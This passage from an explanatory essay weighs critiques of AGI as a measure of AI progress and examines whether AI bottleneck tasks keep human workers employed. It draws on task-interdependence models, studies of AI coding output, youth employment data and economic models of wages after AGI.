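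### Whether to drop AGI as a yardstick

Other critics would stop using AGI to measure progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in May 2025 in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked once it had exploded and affected the war at once. They argue that AGI would be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects, because businesses, workers and laws take decades to adapt to a new technology, as they did with electricity.

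They also find a fault in each of the usual ways to define AGI:

- *By its impact.* Outperforming people at most economically valuable work depends on the world as well as the AI. An AI can't do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it run experiments on patients, however able it is.
- *By its internal workings.* Researchers can't easily observe whether a system truly understands cause and effect.
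- *By its behaviour.* This usually means benchmark scores, which companies can raise without making AI more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. There was at least one exception when they wrote this, because such an announcement could still have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. That contract clause is now gone, and the claims of September 2026 fit their view well. Their forecast of decades looks less secure, given how quickly AI has changed programming. They accept the need for early warning of AI that rapidly improves itself, but point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, because a system could be AGI without being close to rapid self-improvement.

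Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal for researchers. They describe six traps that they think it makes worse:

- People who share the word assume they share a goal.
- Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- A goal that sounds purely technical hides choices about values.
- Money, fashion or luck can make a goal popular without any good reason for it.
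- Promising a tool for everything postpones the question of what it is for.
- A few well-funded companies choose the goal, and most of the people it affects have no say.

The trap of fashionable goals comes closest to Mollick's concern. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of deep learning, the method behind today's models, which AI researchers neglected for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. This shows that a whole field can overlook something valuable, but here it was a research method rather than something AI could already do, and the AGI standard wasn't the cause.

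Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. Comparing AI with average experts at one task at a time would fit this advice well. They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, and credit DeepMind's Levels of AGI with avoiding some of the traps. They still prefer to drop AGI, because people want it precisely as a single goal for the whole field, and because the word encourages hype however carefully somebody defines it. If the field must have one goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, so it also needs some defence of vague goals.

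In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with the destination of a drive to the Bay Area. A vague destination still gives a clear direction from far away. San Francisco and San Jose are about 40 miles apart, but from New York they are in almost the same direction, less than one degree apart. From a town 40 miles from each, they are 60 degrees apart, so a driver has to know which city to head for.

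The history of the term supports Irving. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". When working AI systems could filter spam or recognise postcodes, researchers could usefully aim for something more general without agreeing on an end point.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts this about the past but thinks AI is now too close for it to work. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and places today's systems inside it. They meet some people's definitions and fall far short of others', so two people discussing "AGI" may mean completely different machines. If abilities had improved evenly, AI might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences wouldn't have mattered. Toner would rather name particular milestones, such as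 AI that does all of AI research by itself, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

Toner's criticism applies more to the word "AGI" than to the any-task standard. The standard is among the most demanding definitions of AGI, and no system is close to meeting it when physical tasks are included. It can therefore still serve as a destination, and a government preparing for machines that can do all work has good reason to consider it. But the standard can't show how far AI has come. An insurer deciding whether to let AI settle claims next year needs to know how well AI does that task, which the standard doesn't measure.

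## Does the single standard make people look more replaceable than they are?

Mollick's second criticism of the any-task standard is about people. He argued in 2024 that it makes them seem easier to replace than they are. He gave this point as little space as the first, but the argument behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tasks in a job depend on one another, so bad work on one reduces the value of the rest.
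2. AI beats people at some of those tasks and is much worse at others.
3. Employers can't simply remove the tasks AI is bad at.
4. The job therefore still needs a person, even if AI wins at most of its tasks.

The first premise is true of most professional work, but not of every job. A lawyer's excellent brief is worth little if it argues for something the client doesn't want. But a freelancer who designs logos and translates menus has two unrelated tasks, and losing one to AI doesn't affect the other.

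The any-task standard covers every task, including the last one, but people look replaceable when somebody expresses progress towards it as a percentage. In September 2026, an OpenAI executive called AGI 80% complete. That doesn't mean AI can replace 80% of workers, though people could easily conclude that it does.

People can make the same mistake when they read studies of how "exposed" jobs are to AI. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas discusses a 2023 estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks done by 19% of American workers. A task counted as exposed if AI could at least halve the time a person needs for it. The estimate measured only where AI could be useful, but people who hear that a job is 80% exposed tend to picture 80% of it disappearing.

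### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that AI does badly and that limits the value of everything else it does in the same job. Mollick developed this idea in *The Shape of AI*, his December 2025 essay on One Useful Thing, where he wrote that "A system is only as functional as its worst components."

Some bottlenecks are weaknesses in the AI. Mollick thought language models couldn't yet replace therapists because they are too agreeable, and a therapist sometimes has to push back. Other bottlenecks don't depend on the AI's ability. AI might find promising drugs ten times faster, but clinical trials would still have to recruit patients and wait for results. This kind of bottleneck can last however good AI gets, but it protects only workers whose job is the slow step, so slow trials wouldn't protect a chemist who looks for new drugs.

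Unusual cases can also be a bottleneck. Mollick describes a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The model did in two days what would normally take about 12 years of work, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet Mollick concluded that the process still needed a human expert.

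The Cochrane example supports the criticism less than it first seems to, because a person was still needed for only a tiny fraction of the original work. AI agents can now send emails, so part of this bottleneck has probably gone.

Mollick expects AI companies to concentrate on such weaknesses. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. In Mollick's example, language models could summarise a book well for over a year before they could make attractive slides about it, because they had to build each slide in code. When Google released a much better image generator, its software could draw the whole slide as a picture, and the skill at summarising suddenly became useful. Mollick writes that bottlenecks stop even very smart AI from easily replacing people, at least for now.

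### A job with ten tasks

A simple model shows how much one weak task can matter. Let a project consist of ten tasks, and let $q_i$ be the chance of getting task $i$ right. If any mistake ruins the project and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a good result is

$$Q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_{10}.$$

| Who does the work | Calculation | Chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|
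| A person | $0.9^{10}$ | 0.35 |
| AI that is weak at the tenth task | $0.99^9 \times 0.5$ | 0.46 |
| AI on nine tasks, the person on the tenth | $0.99^9 \times 0.9$ | 0.82 |
| AI that has improved at the tenth task | $0.99^9 \times 0.95$ | 0.87 |

The weak AI does better alone than the person does, so an employer who could have only one of them should choose the AI. But if the person takes over the tenth task, they raise the chance of success by 0.37, slightly more than the 0.35 chance they would have doing the whole project alone.

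Better AI can also make the person more valuable. If the AI only matched the person's score of 0.9 on each of the first nine tasks, the person's work on the tenth would add just 0.15. Raising the AI's score on those nine tasks to 0.99 more than doubles what the person adds. Mollick's criticism is most convincing here, because someone who only counted tasks would see the AI win nine out of ten and assume that the person hardly mattered.

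The last row shows the limit. Once AI scores 0.95 on the tenth task, giving that task back to the person would lower the chance of success from 0.87 to 0.82. AI only has to score above the person's 0.9 for this to happen. The change would be easy to miss, because AI's average score across all ten tasks rises only from 94% to 99%.

The example is generous to the person because it assumes that they do the tenth task and leave the other nine alone, but in experiments on synergy, people often made a stronger AI's work worse.

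### O-ring and weak-link production

Economists call a job like this an O-ring job. Michael Kremer introduced the idea in 1993 and named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply it to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. They add that a worker who gives up some tasks has more time for the others, which the ten-task example leaves out.

In their model, as Imas explains it, a worker divides $h$ hours equally among $n$ tasks and achieves a quality of $ah/n$ on each, where $a$ measures skill. A machine then takes over $k$ tasks at quality $\theta$. The worker spreads the same hours over the remaining $n-k$ tasks, so output changes from

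$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Output rises if

$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}.$$

In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over five needs to be only half as good at them as the worker was. If it takes over nine, it needs to be 77% as good. The worker makes up the difference by giving the remaining tasks more attention. Wages can therefore rise when a firm automates part of a job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual measures of exposure overstate how many people AI will displace.

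These percentages depend on quality rising in proportion to time, without limit, which is too optimistic for many tasks. A lawyer with twice as long to think about strategy may do it better, but probably not twice as well, and spending twice as long on a phone call to a client doesn't make the call twice as good.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a related model for whole industries and the economy. Each task $i$ has an output $Y_i$, and in its simplest form total output is

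$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential. If $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and each of ten tasks has an output of 10, total output is 1. Infinite output on nine of the tasks would raise the total only to 10, because the tenth, which economists call a weak link, would still limit it.

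Weak links are one reason powerful technology can have modest effects. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can quickly solve a set of equations, but somebody has to decide which ones to solve.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. These figures are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks were automated in the past, so they are better as an illustration than as a forecast.

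### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI writes code well and every stage leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared people who started using AI with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

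| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one does little to make up for less of the other. Writing code is only part of the job, and people still have to review it, fit it together and decide when it is ready.

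Releases are an imperfect measure of final output, since a developer might put three times as many improvements into each one. But the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces and found that although there were more new apps, their total use hadn't increased, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The apps may be worse, or users may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where the results could be different.

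In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied records for 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience. The firm approached its target in the tenth month.

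The bottleneck moved to code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more and more reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, although this measure wouldn't detect code that works but is hard to maintain.

AI sped up one task, and human review became the new bottleneck, which seems to fit Mollick's argument. But within months the firm had started to automate review too, and automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did.

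The firm encouraged AI and put no limit on its use, so He and colleagues think its gains are closer to the most a firm could expect than to an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using AI, which makes the exact size of the effect uncertain. Neither study measured how many programmers a firm needs, so neither can show whether the extra output saved jobs or put them at risk.

### Employment in exposed occupations

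If AI had made people broadly replaceable, employment should have fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most. Employment hasn't fallen across the economy, but young workers in those occupations are doing worse than other young people.

Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, presents the latest results of a Stanford study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

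Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Other data fit this pattern:

- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that American unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work.
- In the US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), new graduates with the most exposed degrees had a five-point fall in initial employment and a 13% fall in earnings, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.
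- Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that French firms gave fewer permanent contracts to young people in exposed occupations. But total employment at firms that use AI heavily was much the same as elsewhere.

Not every study finds a loss. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent American graduates was no higher in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might first be widespread enough to matter, than in earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Census Bureau's findings, because an average over all graduates can hide a fall among those with the most exposed degrees.

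The cause is also disputed. A review from Brookings, an American think tank, calls the evidence inconclusive and cites research in which job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release. Rising interest rates would explain that timing better. The Stanford economists reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. But they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends started before AI was widely used, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys.

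AI probably explains part of the gap. The Stanford study found that employment fell among young workers in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. AI is good at using what people have written down. If experienced workers do the bottleneck tasks and beginners do the tasks AI has learned, Mollick's criticism is right about experienced workers but too optimistic about beginners. Hiring fewer beginners would also leave employers with fewer experienced workers later.

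### When the bottleneck gives way

A person whom AI can't replace yet may still be replaceable, and lists of things only people can do have quickly gone out of date. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues named solving truly new problems as a lasting human advantage. Their evidence included the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the best AI systems initially scored under 5% in 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%. Other advantages on their list have lasted longer. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 figures they cite.

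Replacement may also come suddenly. Imas describes a task that would cost $10 million to automate. If it is one of 20 tasks that still need a person, the firm spends the $10 million and still has to keep the worker. If it is the last one, automating it also saves the worker's whole salary, so the firm has a much stronger reason to pay. A reader of the essay concluded that people in jobs with many tasks will become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

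By the same reasoning, jobs with few tasks are the most vulnerable, even if AI can't do them yet. Imas worries more about lorry drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, although consultants rank higher on most measures of exposure to AI. A long-distance driver mostly does one thing, and a firm that automates it no longer needs the driver.

The premise that employers can't remove the tasks AI is bad at is the weakest of the three, because firms can redesign jobs. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could give each radiologist a broader job that combines talking to other doctors with checking the AI. Or it could have a few senior doctors do all the talking and hire a specialist to monitor the AI. People would still do the human tasks in both cases, but some of the radiologists might not have the right skills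 for either job.

A firm can also preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task, according to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026). For example, a senior lawyer might keep a full range of work because AI has replaced the junior who prepared the documents.

The order of the work matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that AI tends to do several steps in a row, and that jobs use less AI when the steps it can do are scattered among steps it can't. A firm can therefore get more out of AI by rearranging the work so that a person is needed once at the end instead of at five separate points.

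### One worker for ten

Even if every project needs a person, the same projects may need fewer people in total. In the ten-task example, the person does one task instead of ten. If all the tasks take equally long, that person can now serve ten projects in the time one used to take. If the number of projects stays the same, nine out of ten workers have nothing to do.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested optimistically in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans points out that the remaining work may not expand enough to keep everyone busy. Gans thinks the outcome depends largely on what the tasks are and how they relate to each other, but demand matters too.

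Let AI make each worker $A$ times as productive, and let the price fall in proportion. If the elasticity of demand is $\varepsilon$, customers buy $A^{\varepsilon}$ times as much, and the number of workers changes by a factor of

$$\frac{A^{\varepsilon}}{A} = A^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

If workers become ten times as productive and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, a firm with 100 workers would need only 32. With an elasticity of 1.5, it would need 316. The same AI, with the same bottleneck, can therefore shrink an occupation by about two-thirds or triple it. People probably won't want ten times as many tax returns, but they might want far more legal advice if it were cheap.

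The workers who remain won't necessarily earn more. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that their pay depends on which tasks the firm automates. If software takes over the simple parts of an accounting clerk's job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and wages tend to rise. If a machine takes over the hardest parts of a job, more people can do what is left and wages tend to fall. A bottleneck task may be essential and still pay badly because almost anyone can do it.

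### Better at every task, but not always cheaper

A machine that fully met the any-task standard would be better than people at every task, so the argument from bottlenecks would no longer apply. People could still have work, because employers care about cost as well as ability.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar:

$$\frac{\psi_k}{r} \ge \frac{\psi_\ell}{w}.$$

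Here $\psi_k$ is what a machine produces in an hour, $r$ is the machine's hourly cost, and $\psi_\ell$ and $w$ are the worker's output and wage. If a machine is twice as productive as a person but costs three times as much, the task would still go to the person, even though the machine is better at it.

Machines could also be too busy to do every task. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or check ten contracts in an hour, while a person can do only one of either. The machine is better at both, but it could write ten reports in the six minutes it takes to check a contract. It therefore makes sense to have people check contracts, which frees the machine to write reports. Economists call this comparative advantage. It depends on how much worse people are at each task, so people can be worse at both and still be useful.

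Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. Rearranging the condition above gives the highest wage at which a firm would still choose the person:

$$w = r \times \frac{\psi_\ell}{\psi_k}.$$

If the machine costs $200 an hour, the person can earn up to $20 for checking contracts. If the machine's cost falls to $20 an hour, that limit falls to $2. Cheap machines therefore threaten wages more than clever ones do. If firms could have as many machines as they liked at almost no cost, comparative advantage would be worth almost nothing.

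Some customers also want a human to do the work, as the Quinnipiac poll on medical scans showed. This demand doesn't depend on people being better or cheaper than AI, so it might outlast both advantages. But preferences can change, particularly if the human version becomes much more expensive, and nobody knows how many jobs this demand could support.

### Wages after AGI

Economists disagree about what would happen to wages if machines could do all the work that matters for growth. Pascual Restrepo is among the more optimistic about how high wages would be. Fortune (2026) quotes the argument that "AGI does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them." A skill would be worth the cost of replicating it with computing power. If computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources, average wages would be higher than before AGI.

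Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from accessory work, which isn't. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, gets the computing power first, which would leave people with jobs that weren't important enough to automate. Mollick uses "bottleneck" in almost the opposite sense, to mean a task that keeps a person in the job because AI does it badly.

Wages could rise and still become a tiny share of all income. If workers receive 60% of all income today, and total wages double while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 1.2%. People who owned no machines or land would be better off than they are now but far poorer than those who did.

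Other models are less reassuring. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, wages depend on whether automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. If it does, displaced workers have to compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. If capital grows faster, each remaining worker has more machines to complement, which pushes wages up. Resources in fixed supply could also hold back growth.

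In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), growth is explosive but wages stagnate in the long run. This may be compatible with Restrepo's result, because wages could settle above today's level and then stop rising. The last stretch of automation is always slow in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model, so people would keep a shrinking share of tasks for a long time.

Wages can also collapse before that share reaches zero. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income depends on how fast the tasks that need people disappear and how fast better tools and a richer economy raise the value of those that remain. It collapses if the tasks disappear faster than their value rises. Nobody can yet measure either rate for an economy with AGI, so economists who agree on most of the theory can still expect very different wages.
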